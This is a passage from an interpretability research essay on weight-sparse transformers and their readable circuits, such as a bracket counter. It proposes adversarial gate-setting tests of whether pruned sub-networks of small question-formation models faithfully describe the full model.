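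This is much stronger evidence than a good score after pruning. The circuit came from short examples that the model got right, and it led to a correct prediction of where the full model would fail. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way, although the shared weakness could have other causes.

The circuits still don't meet the strictest standards. Gao and colleagues say that it should be possible to replace an irrelevant part's value with any value it takes on other inputs, as well as with its average, without changing the model's behaviour. In early experiments this was much harder to achieve. Only some of their circuits are as tidy as the bracket counter.

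Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their internal vectors. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type. They describe this work as preliminary.

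### Testing the hierarchical and linear sub-networks

Nobody seems to have applied an adversary to the question-formation models, although they are small enough to make this easy. The Gen-prune sub-network from step 15,000 would fail, because the adversary could reopen every closed gate and restore the full model, which gives the hierarchical answer only 30% of the time. We would learn nothing new from this failure, since Gen-prune was never meant to describe what the full model does.

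Train-prune is a better candidate. Its sub-network of about ten heads and the full model both get nearly every familiar sentence right, so the sub-network could accurately describe how the model handles those sentences. To test this, a researcher could hold the ten gates open and have an optimiser search for the settings of the other 38, anywhere between 0 and 1 and the same for all sentences, that cause the most errors. If accuracy stayed high, the ten heads would determine the model's answers regardless of the other heads' settings. If it collapsed, some of the other 38 must be able to override the ten, and the full model must rely on other heads to prevent this. Repeating the attack with ten random heads held open would show how much damage to expect from this kind of attack in general.

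The obvious model for testing the hierarchical sub-network is one that scores 100% on the generalisation set without pruning. The sub-network and the full model agree on that set, and the adversary would show whether the heads that Gen-prune keeps determine the full model's output. A model that scores 0% would allow the same test of the linear sub-network.

At step 15,000, when the model's answers don't fully follow either rule, a modified search could sort the heads into those that must be on, those that must be off, and those that can take any setting. An adversary would set the gates in the last group, which the search would try to make as large as possible. The fewer heads that must be off, the more likely the full model already computes the hierarchical answer.

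Parameter decomposition could help where whole heads are too coarse a unit to separate rules, as they may be in the models with one head per layer. Its rank-one pieces could separate two rules that use the same head. The decomposition has to match the full model's probabilities, so it should also capture a rule that another rule overrides, provided that the overridden rule makes the model noticeably less confident in its answer.

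Finally, researchers could train weight-sparse transformers on the ambiguous questions. The extra computation would matter less for models this small, but sparse training might favour one of the rules, so they would first have to compare many sparse and ordinary copies. They could then read a circuit and predict its mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. For example, a circuit that skips one auxiliary after "who" or "that" should fail when one relative clause is nested inside another, and so should the unpruned model if it uses the circuit.
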